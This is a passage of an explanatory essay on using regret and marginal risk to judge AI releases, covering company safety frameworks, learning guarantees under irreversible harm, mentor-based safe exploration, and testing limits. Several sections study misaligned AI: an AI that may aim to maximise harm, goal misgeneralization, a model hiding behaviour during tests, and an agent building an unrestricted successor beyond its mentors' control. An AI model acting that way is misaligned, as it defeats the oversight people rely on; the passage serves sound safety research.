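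Stoye also required that mixing every option with the same fixed alternative should not affect the choice. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the developer's choice takes effect or the government runs the defence programme instead. Averaged over the coin toss, the losses are 45 if safe and 50 if dangerous for full release, 55 and 30 for restricted release, and 70 and 25 for holding back. Someone minimising the largest average loss would now choose full release, but would hold back if there were no coin toss. Someone minimising the largest regret would choose restricted release in both cases, because the coin toss halves every regret.

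Minimising expected loss satisfies both this condition and Chernoff's, but it requires probabilities. A chooser without them has to decide which condition to give up. According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, the version of regret that uses no probabilities also requires a symmetry condition, which roughly forbids the chooser from treating any state as more likely than another.

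### Missing data and AI of unknown alignment

Dominitz and Manski apply these criteria to missing data. They doubt that AI systems built mainly on machine learning will handle it better than people do, because no amount of similar data reveals outcomes nobody recorded. Suppose a developer can examine 80% of its model's conversations and finds harm in 1% of them. If it knows nothing about the other 20%, the overall rate could be from 0.8% to 20.8%. For a forecaster penalised by the square of the error, minimax regret gives the midpoint, 10.8%, which is never wrong by more than 10 points. Someone who assumed the unseen conversations resembled the others would say 1%. Getting access to some of the missing conversations would narrow the range, but examining more of the kind it can already see would not.

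In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask how much to rely on an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that its goals may conflict with its user's. In their model, a designer gains 1 for each patient whose treatment works, loses 1 for each whose treatment fails, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. The designer knows the overall success rate but not which patients would benefit. The AI may be able to tell, but the designer does not know whether its goal is to help or to do as much damage as possible.

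The designer has two safeguards. One is to fix the share of patients who get the treatment, so that the AI decides only which patients get it. The other is to limit the information the AI receives, for example by withholding anything that would identify a group of patients in which fewer than a third would benefit.

In their example, the treatment works for four in nine patients. The designer could give the AI full information and have it treat four-ninths of the patients. At best, the AI picks exactly those who benefit, and the average payoff is 0.44 per patient. At worst, it picks only patients who do not benefit, and the average payoff is −0.44, so the possible loss is as large as the possible gain.

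Limiting the information improves this trade-off. If the AI cannot identify a group with a success rate below one-third, and treats one patient in six, the best payoff is 0.17 and the worst is only −0.06. This limit still lets the AI find patients who are certain to benefit, but stops it from finding those the treatment is certain to fail. Fudenberg and Liang prove that a one-sided limit like this is best when the treatment is more likely to fail than to work. When the treatment is more likely to work, the designer should instead limit how well the AI can identify patients who would benefit, because a misaligned AI could leave them untreated.

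Fudenberg and Liang choose among such designs by a weighted average of the best and worst payoffs, not by regret. But their formulas can also be used to calculate regret if the best and worst cases are treated as the only two states. The highest available payoff is 0.44 in the best case and 0 in the worst case, obtained by ignoring the AI.

| Design | Share treated | Best payoff | Worst payoff | Maximum regret |
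|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 0% | 0 | **0** | 0.44 |
| No group below a one-third success rate | 17% | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| No group below a two-ninths success rate | 29% | 0.29 | −0.16 | **0.16** |
| Full information | 44% | **0.44** | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The third design has the lowest maximum regret of any design the model allows. A designer who puts five-eighths of the weight on the worst case would choose the more cautious second design, and one who cares only about the worst case would ignore the AI. Minimising maximum regret leads to more reliance on the AI than either approach because it counts the patients whom an aligned AI would have helped.

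With several groups of patients, the designer should rely on the AI first in groups where the treatment's success rate is close to 50%, because the AI has the most to add where the designer's own information is least decisive. In another of their examples, the success rate is 44% for patients aged 18–39, 70% for those aged 40–75 and 10% for those over 75. As the designer puts more weight on the worst case, they should stop relying on the AI for the oldest group first and the youngest group last.

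These safeguards work because no single patient's treatment can do more than 1 unit of harm. A designer who fixes the share treated therefore also limits the total harm a misaligned AI can cause. The same limit on the number of decisions would give little protection if one decision, such as helping a single customer make a biological weapon, could cause a catastrophe.

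## What should a release be compared with?

A limit on regret needs a comparator, which is the option or policy whose loss the regulator subtracts from the loss of the release. In the earlier release example, the comparator was the best of the developer's own options in each state. AI companies more often compare a new model with what already exists, and call the difference marginal risk. The choice of comparator can change whether a release passes.

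### One release and five comparators

Suppose a regulator lets a new model add at most $20 million a year to the expected harm from cybercrime. After the release, total harm would be $165 million a year. All the figures are illustrative.

| Comparator | Yearly harm under the comparator | Added by the release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working without AI | $100 million | $65 million | Fail |
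| No model from this developer, and customers do without | $140 million | $25 million | Fail |
| The developer's previous model stays in use | $150 million | $15 million | Pass |
| No model from this developer, and customers use a rival's | $160 million | $5 million | Pass |
| Best option in hindsight: release to vetted defenders only | $130 million | $35 million | Fail |

As a comparator, "no release" could mean any of the three middle rows. To choose between them, the developer has to guess what its customers would do without the release, and nobody can check that guess if the release goes ahead.

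The previous model is the easiest comparator to test, because the developer can run the same evaluations on both models. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, similarly recommend comparing an AI system directly with the process it replaces, because the correct answers needed to measure either one's absolute risk are often unavailable or expensive. However, a direct comparison does not measure any danger the two share.

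The result of comparing a model with unaided people depends on who those people are and what other tools they have. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI considers whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. The same model might help an expert very little. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that many such comparisons need better human data before we can learn much from them.

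The best option in hindsight is the strictest comparator a developer could have matched. In the table, that option is giving the model to vetted defenders, who would have used it to fix flaws before attackers found them. But the developer may never learn that they would have done so, and a developer that writes its own list of options could leave that one out.

### How marginal risk differs from regret

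Marginal risk subtracts the harm in whatever world someone picks as the baseline. Regret subtracts the loss of the best available option. If the baseline is one of the developer's own options, the two are related as follows:

Regret of release = (loss of release − loss of baseline) + (loss of baseline − loss of best option)

When loss counts only harm, the first bracket is the marginal risk and the second is the baseline's regret. With the previous model as the baseline, they are $15 million and $20 million in the table, which add up to $35 million. A marginal-risk test therefore leaves out the $20 million of avoidable harm that the developer was already causing.

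Marginal risk can exceed regret if the developer could not have chosen the baseline. Compared with unaided people, the release has a marginal risk of $65 million, nearly twice the regret. No company can bring back a world without AI, and some of that harm comes from other companies' models, so this developer could not have prevented it.

Koessler and colleagues favour marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. But they want the limit stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Marginal risk is less useful for dangers that AI creates, such as systems escaping human control. Murray and colleagues note that these dangers have no baseline without AI, so their marginal risk equals their total risk.

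### The argument from collective action

The total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic therefore argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, so its pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

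If the argument is right, it is a mistake to compare a release with a world in which nobody has such a model. But it also gives every company an excuse, so Anthropic's policy adds requirements when the company relies on it. They apply if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. Its Risk Report must then

- compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors',
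- explain how that comparison affected its assessment,
- set out any benefits of continuing, and
- describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the argument plays a major role in the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly, though all the required approvers are part of Anthropic's own governance.

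The policy defines marginal risk relative to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to prevent the risks from rivals' models, but a government could restrict all of those models at once. GovAI accepts that the collective action problem is real and concludes that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push harder for regulation.

Comparing a release with rivals' models can also raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own models until it does.

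OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes a narrower clause, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way, so the clause may not last.

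OpenAI's framework therefore uses two comparators. A model can count as dangerous compared with the tools available in 2021 and still get weaker safeguards because of what a rival has released since.

### When a second risky model adds risk

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 made some comparison with rivals' models. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, a sensible measure in general, but they doubt that a company can weaken its safeguards to a rival's level without adding risk. For deliberate misuse, weaker safeguards would add no risk only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. But a terrorist might know only the more famous model,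 or use each model for what it does best.

Accidents tend to increase with the number of users. If a rival's chatbot gives bad medical advice to 10 million people, a second chatbot that gives the same advice to another 10 million roughly doubles the harm. The risk of losing control can add up in a similar way. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing loss of control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

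More generally, if the chance of a catastrophe is already b, a new model with an independent chance r of causing one raises the total by

r × (1 − b)

If b is 1%, a model with a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe adds 9.9 percentage points to the risk. If b is 90%, the same model adds only 1 point, because the catastrophe would probably happen anyway. A limit on marginal risk is therefore easiest to meet when the rest of the industry is most dangerous. The small figure correctly measures the effect of a company that can't influence its rivals, but it is a poor guide for a regulator, who could act on all the companies together.

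Meta's framework has an extreme version of this problem. Williams and colleagues report that a model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would reach the threshold, although withholding both would prevent the attack.

Companies also know little about each other's models. A rival may exaggerate what its model can do or keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to believe that the rival's model is capable and poorly protected. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies include the models they expect rivals to release in the comparison, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

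### How baselines drift

If the baseline includes every model already released, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose each release increases the total risk by 10%. The total is then about 2.6 times the original after ten releases (1.1¹⁰) and 6.7 times after twenty. Limiting each increase to 10% of the *original* risk slows the growth, but ten such releases still double the total.

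This calculation assumes that old models stay in use and defences don't improve. A new model that replaces an older one may add much less harm, and software companies may fix flaws faster than attackers find them. But an AI company that looks only at what its latest release adds would not notice if older models stayed in use or fixes fell behind.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make total risk grow exponentially. It objects most to comparing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, with the same company's previous one, because nobody can withdraw such a model after its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. But it finds that most evaluations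 still make no systematic comparison, and that a comparison on release day does not show what users could later do by retraining the model.

Companies also use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that total risk could rise undetected while each company believes it is being careful. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say whether their baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available. In the cybercrime example, the figure could be $65 million or $5 million, depending on which of these baselines is used.

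### Fixed dates and limits on the total

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. Anthropic does this in its threshold for novel weapons, which covers work that a team could do with a model's help but would otherwise need to recruit a world-leading specialist to do. Its example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Against a fixed baseline, the tenth release in the series above would show an increase of about 160% instead of 10%.

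A fixed baseline gets harder to estimate over time. By 2030, criminals and their victims will both have changed their methods, so nobody will be able to observe how much cybercrime there would have been with the tools of 2023. A developer will also fail the test if its rivals' models have already raised harm by the permitted amount, however safe its own model is.

Another remedy is to limit the total increase in risk. If ten releases together may raise risk by at most 10%, each can add about 0.96% on average. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar risk budget for a single AI system, limiting how much risk each component may contribute. A regulator could extend the idea to the whole industry, but it would have to decide how to share the budget. Allocating it first come, first served would reward companies for rushing. Letting a company add a model only when a riskier one leaves the market would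 reward safety, but would be difficult to apply to open-weight models. The regulator would also need to estimate absolute risk, and companies use marginal risk largely because absolute risk is hard to estimate.

No company can impose such a limit on its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. If every leading company complied, none would fall behind by waiting. But OpenAI has not said where the limits should be, and it wants them to rise as human capabilities grow. If people become more capable mainly by using AI, the human baseline could drift too.

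### Whose regret counts?

A developer's regret can differ from the public's even if both use the same comparator. In the earlier release example, restricted release gives up 20 units of benefit and holding back gives up 50. The remaining losses are harm. Suppose the developer receives half of the benefit as profit and bears a tenth of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers.

| Option | Public's loss if safe | Public's loss if dangerous | Developer's loss if safe | Developer's loss if dangerous |
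|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | **0** | 100 | **0** | **10** |
| Restricted release | 20 | 60 | 10 | 14 |
| Holding back | 50 | **50** | 25 | 25 |

Full release is best for the developer whether or not the model is dangerous, so the developer's private regret is zero. The developer could truthfully report that it had met the strictest possible regret limit, even though the public's maximum regret from the same choice is 50.

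Full release is no longer the developer's best option in the dangerous state once the developer bears more than a sixth of the harm. Developers can also be too cautious. If a developer received only 5% of the benefit and bore 20% of the harm, it would minimise its own maximum regret by holding back, even though restricted release would minimise the public's maximum regret.

Legal liability can bring the two closer together. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five companies' mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could use the marginal-risk defence and say that the exposure at its mine made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable. Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

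Public benefits are also hard to count fairly. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to harms that nobody can quantify and to effects on public goods. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it can count its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy among the benefits. That benefit may be real, but a company is likely to overrate it. A regulator that wanted to limit public regret would have to decide for itself which benefits count and how much weight to give people who bear the risk without using the model.

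## Do AI systems with low regret avoid catastrophes?

An AI system that learns while it acts makes a long series of decisions, and researchers usually judge it by its cumulative regret, the running total of its losses minus those of a reference policy. Low cumulative regret does not in general prevent catastrophes, because a system can have a low average loss and still cause a rare disaster. Low regret offers more protection when the harm is permanent and the reference policy avoids it, but the main proofs for that case rely on a mentor who knows a safe action.

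### What a low average allows

Learning theorists usually aim for sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. If total regret is √T, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps approaching zero.

Suppose a system matches the reference policy except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it causes an accident with a loss of 50. It has 20 accidents in the first million rounds, so its total regret is also 1,000. Its average regret approaches zero too, although the accidents never stop.

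Most proofs also assume that the loss in any round is between 0 and 1. If the loss can be as high as M, the bound on regret is M times as large. For example, a standard algorithm that chooses between two options, and sees the loss from each afterwards, has an average regret of at most about 0.59 × M/√T after T rounds. If M is 10,000, it takes about 35 million rounds to guarantee an average regret below 1.

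*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) drops this assumption and allows a single action to be arbitrarily harmful. Its cautious algorithm can abstain from acting, and has sublinear regret if the inputs all come from one fixed distribution. This guarantee helps only where abstaining is safe and attackers do not change their methods.

### Why most proofs assume that errors can be undone

Typical learning algorithms try every action to find the best one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why this fails when errors are permanent. An agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to Heaven, where the reward in every later round is high (say 1), and the other leads to Hell, where it is low (say 0). The agent has no way to tell which is which. If it picks the first action with probability p,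 its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)(T − 1) if that action leads to Heaven, and p(T − 1) if it leads to Hell. The larger of these is at least (T − 1)/2, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

Researchers mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. Some assume that the environment resets after each attempt, as a video game does, and others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A less obvious way is to compare the agent with the reference policy only from the agent's current state onwards. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad.

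Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that most approaches with performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. The second assumption is reasonable for a robot that learns in a simulator, but nobody can reset the world after a released model makes a mistake.

Experiments in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) suggest that the problem is practical as well as theoretical. The benchmark contains a trap that the experimenters can make harder to escape. As they did so, methods designed to learn without resets or to explore safely increasingly got stuck in it, while methods that had resets kept learning. Some of the failed methods had learned a recovery policy, but it worked only when the agent still had enough force to get out. Another method, MoReFree, eventually learned to cross the trap at speed without getting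 stuck. But it had already got stuck while exploring, so if the trap were a real catastrophe, the good final policy would have come too late to prevent it.

### A safe controller with high regret

Ho shows that a controller can have low regret without being safe, even in a system with one variable, like the earlier drone. Each step multiplies the drone's offset by a growth factor g, then adds the controller's correction and a gust of at most 1 in either direction. The factor g is fixed but unknown, and lies between −Δ and Δ, inclusive. The drone starts on target.

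The lowest peak offset that any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ, or 11 if Δ is 10. A first gust can move the drone from 0 to 1. The controller learns nothing about g from this move, because g was multiplied by an offset of zero. It must then act without knowing whether g is 10 or −10, so its safest choice is to make no correction. If g is 10 and another full gust arrives, the offset jumps to 10 × 1 + 1 = 11. The controller can work out g from that jump and then keep the offset at 1 or below.

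Ho also constructs a reckless controller with low regret. It mostly copies the best controller, but at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on it pushes the drone off target, harder each time. Every step with an offset clearly above 1 counts as a mistake. A controller given g would make none, so the regret equals the number of mistakes. Each push causes at most three, so in a million steps the pushes cause fewer than 60, and other causes add a limited number. The regret grows only with the logarithm of T, but the strength of the pushes has no upper limit, so neither does the peak offset.

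Counting mistakes ignores their size, but the problem remains if regret measures the total size of the offsets instead. If the push at step t has size √t, the pushes in the first million steps add up to about 2,500, or an average of 0.0025 per step, but the largest is more than 700.

The controller with the best peak does badly on this second measure. Suppose g is 1, a weak first gust moves the drone to 1/11, and the air is then still. The drone's movements are consistent with every possible value of g, so the controller keeps using the middle of the range, zero, and makes no correction. The offset therefore stays at 1/11, whereas a controller given g would remove it in one step. The regret grows in proportion to T, reaching about 91,000 after a million steps, even though the drone is never more than 1/11 from its target.

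A regulator's ranking of the two controllers would depend on how it measured loss. If it used total offset, it would eventually prefer the reckless one. Counting mistakes would reverse the ranking, because the best controller makes only a limited number of mistakes however long it runs.

Ho's result covers one variable, exact measurements, and corrections of any size without penalty. It does not show that ordinary learning algorithms resemble the reckless controller, which disturbs the drone needlessly. Ho expects the lowest achievable peak to grow roughly as Δⁿ in a system with n variables, but has not proved this. The guarantee also requires g to stay fixed. If g could change at every step, no controller could guarantee any limit once Δ reached 1.

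Ho also analyses controllers that experiment for a while and then commit to one fixed rule. If Δ is at least 1, their peak can reach at least 1 + 2Δ, which is 21 in the example instead of 11. The peak has no limit if the experimental pushes are never stronger than the gusts, because the wind can cancel every push and leave the controller with no information. A developer that tests a model and then stops adjusting its safeguards is in a loosely similar position if the model can hide its behaviour during the tests.

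One simple response is to make safety a separate requirement. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has sublinear regret and, with high probability, satisfies a safety constraint throughout learning. These guarantees come from different theorems, but both require the agent's model of its environment to give reliable error estimates, which is a hard condition for a frontier model to meet.

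### Asking for help

Regret can account for permanent harm if the reference policy starts from the same state as the agent and avoids the harm. Suppose a mistake adds a loss of 1 in every remaining round, and the agent never does better than the reference policy. If the agent's regret over a million rounds is at most 10,000, it can have at most a 2% chance of making the mistake in the first half, because a mistake then adds at least 500,000 to its regret. But the same bound would allow an agent that is certain to make the mistake when 10,000 rounds remain. The protection therefore depends on how far ahead the regulator counts losses.

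Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* defines a trap as a state after which regret grows in proportion to time, whatever the agent does. Any algorithm with sublinear regret must therefore learn to avoid traps without falling into them. In the paper, the agent can hand any decision to a human adviser. If the adviser never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action, the agent's performance approaches the best possible, even when the adviser performs worse.

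The proof covers a finite list of possible environments, each with a finite number of states. Kosoy has since worked on regret bounds for agents whose theories are sets of probability distributions, like the ambiguity sets discussed earlier. Such a theory can leave parts of the world unspecified, which matters because no agent could hold a complete description of it.

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, since a real agent will rarely see exactly the same situation twice. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and can ask a mentor at any time what the mentor would do. It works as follows:

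1. The agent predicts the mentor's action in the current situation.
2. It looks for a similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action.
3. If it finds one that is close enough, it takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks, and copies the mentor.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, to improve its predictions.

The main assumption is that advice carries over between similar situations. If a doctor explains how to treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same treatment should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. The agent must measure similarity perfectly, see everything relevant about its situation, and know a fairly simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. The mentor must answer every request before the agent acts.

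Plaut and colleagues first show that the agent's extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor's, added up over all T rounds, approaches zero as T grows. This happens even though more rounds mean more chances to fail, because the agent knows T in advance and, when T is larger, requires a closer match before it acts alone.

This result also gives a limit on regret. A mistake can lose at most the reward from all T rounds, so the regret is at most (T + 1) times the bound on the extra chance of catastrophe. In this proof, avoiding catastrophe leads to low regret, rather than the other way round.

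If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the regret and the number of requests for help both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This is sublinear for every n, but only just when n is large. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of the first million rounds in which the agent asks | Rounds needed to reduce the share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
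| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The bound on the extra chance of catastrophe shrinks at roughly the same rate, so if the agent's situation takes ten numbers to describe, the bound guarantees almost nothing over a million rounds. The agent might do much better than its guarantee, and Plaut and colleagues expect that data collected beforehand could improve the bounds significantly. But a language model's situation takes far more than 100 numbers to describe, and reliably recognising unfamiliar inputs is an open problem. The guarantee is also only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, so it offers no protection if the mentor would cause a catastrophe.

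### Treating novelty as dangerous

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a mentor differently. Its idealised agent considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. The agent's true rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward as low as −L is possible. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

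Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability q that its next move will lead to a reward of −L forever. The most it can expect is then

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q

A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below, which happens if q is at least 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, to show the agent strategies it might otherwise miss. Over time, the share of steps that mentors control approaches zero.

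The agent performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. That is about 10,000 of the first million steps, again ignoring constant factors. A second theorem, on safety, shows that if L is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a short computer program could recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. This is because past data cannot rule out a world in which rewards collapse as soon as that event happens. The agent gives more weight to such a world when the program is shorter.

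Increasing L to satisfy one theorem weakens the bound in the other. Each extra bit in the program that describes the event doubles the L required. The leading terms of the performance bound grow with L², so each time L doubles, it takes about 64 times as many steps to guarantee the same average performance. A catastrophe that takes a long program to describe could therefore require an L so large that the performance guarantee is useless.

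Nobody can compute this agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation. They also acknowledge that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. This is a serious drawback if people want an AI system to make discoveries. The agent might also build a successor that lacks the same restrictions and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

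### Training on high-regret situations

Regret can also guide training, before a system is in use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies AI systems that keep their skills in new situations but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In one example, a simulated mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

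Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner would then score at most 0.01 below the best possible average. Training that stops within 0.01 of that average may therefore produce this mouse. If the cheese is usually away from the corner after release, the mouse could fail in almost every maze.

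Their alternative adds an adversary, a program that keeps choosing the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest. A mouse that ignores the cheese then gets more and more mazes in which the cheese is somewhere else. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze and has a maximum regret of zero. If training brings maximum regret down to 0.01 or less, the mouse's expected score is within 0.01 of the best possible in every maze, however common each type is after release.

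Choosing the mazes with the lowest scores would not give the same guarantee. Every mouse scores zero in an impossible maze, so the adversary could keep choosing it even though the mouse would learn nothing. Regret in that maze is also zero, so an adversary that seeks high regret would not choose it. Savage's ladder showed the same weakness in the worst-case rule.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of simulated maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so a mouse could learn to look for dishes. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. The training mazes mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible, but the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests.

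With ordinary training, the mouse learned the right goal only when at least about 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the wrong goal, or about 1% in the dish version. Regret-based training usually needed fewer of these mazes. In the corner version, every regret-based method worked when they made up 1% of the training mazes. The most advanced method replayed high-regret mazes, made small changes to them, and calculated the best possible score exactly. With this method, the mouse learned the right goal in all three versions at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

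In one of its two kinds of failure, the adversary never came across informative mazes, so it could not use them. The mouse learned the wrong goal when the training mix contained no informative mazes and the adversary's changes could not turn an ordinary maze into one. Allowing changes that could create such mazes solved this.

The other failure came from estimating regret badly. Outside a toy maze, a developer usually cannot calculate the best possible score, so the more realistic methods used the mouse's best score so far in each maze. In the version with keys and chests, the mouse rarely did well by chance when chests were scarce. Its best past score was low, so its estimated regret was also low, and the adversary missed the mazes that mattered. The method that altered mazes then did worse than ordinary training.

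To use regret-based training on a frontier model, a developer would have to generate the rare situations that reveal a wrong goal, estimate how well the best possible model would do in them, and score the model's behaviour there correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume correct scoring, but it is often difficult. Regret-based training is promising for tasks that a developer can simulate and score, such as games and perhaps some kinds of programming, but there is much less reason to expect it to work on open-ended tasks.

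### Regret thresholds for AI agents

*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) proposes writing regret thresholds into the requirements for AI agents. Designers first list situations in which the agent could have chosen a safer action. While the agent runs, a score determines whether it continues normally, acts more cautiously or hands control to a person.

The score rises with the number of times the agent has prompted the user, and with how often the user responds slowly, refuses or gives up. It is not regret in the decision-theoretic sense, because its formula does not compare the loss of two options. In the elderly-care example, a resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a reminder instead of the expected 5. The score is 0.27 after two prompts and 0.56 after five, just below the threshold of 0.6 for more cautious behaviour. A high score could be a useful warning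 that something is wrong, but the score could stay low while an agent does great harm that doesn't annoy its user.

In 100 simulated runs, the new method reduced unnoticed failures to zero, from 96% with a method that relied only on a sensor. It also responded after about 4 steps instead of 72. The comparison favoured the new method because the runs included a frozen sensor and the new method's score did not need a sensor. The data were synthetic, and the researchers chose how often users resisted and how often surprises occurred.

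Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the score to seven language models' recorded responses to 208 scenarios from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. The score would have raised Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate from 84.1% to 90.9%, and that of another model that already refused most of the tasks to 100%. The other five models had refused few or none, and their results barely changed. For this test, the researchers replaced response times with a severity weight for each category of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. An agent in real use would have to identify each request's category itself, and harmful requests often look harmless.

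## Which targets can be tested before a release?

Testing before a release can measure how often a model misbehaves if the misbehaviour is fairly common. It can't show that a catastrophe is as rare as most people would want, or rule out something worse than the worst case the testers found. Measuring regret also requires knowing what would have happened if the developer had chosen a different option. Regulators and other outside evaluators therefore need different evidence for each type of target.

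| What the target limits | What a checker needs | Evidence available today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | A probability for each outcome of the release, and the harm it would do | Misbehaviour rates in tests, past incidents, expert estimates | Rates for rare events, and a way to convert bad outputs into people harmed |
| Worst-case harm | A complete set of cases, and a limit on the harm in each | Red-teaming, capability tests, external limits such as spending caps | The complete set |
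| Regret | The loss from the release and from the comparator, in the same state | Side-by-side tests of old and new models, staged releases | The outcome of the option not taken |

### How many tests without a failure?

The 3/n rule mentioned earlier comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p this gives

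n × p ≈ ln 20 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the tester needs about six million trials with no detected failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes its counts of models cheating in its tests as lower-bound estimates because graders miss some cases. The trials must also be independent, so a million rewordings of ten questions provide far less evidence than a million different questions.

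Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. A model with that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a billion queries. To be 95% confident that the expected number of failures is below one, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure, which is three times the number of queries it wants to cover.

Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours raises the same problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that nobody can test software to that level, because it would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which would take 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also rejected a common shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a majority vote decides the output. Like the calculations for aircraft parts, this method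 assumes that failures are independent, and showing that they are takes just as much testing. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. A developer that combines several AI monitors built on similar models should expect them to share failures too.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian reasoning. If the tester starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

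t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The chance of getting through another period as long as the test without a failure is therefore only 50%. If the period of use is 1,000 times as long as the test, the chance of no failure is about 0.1%.

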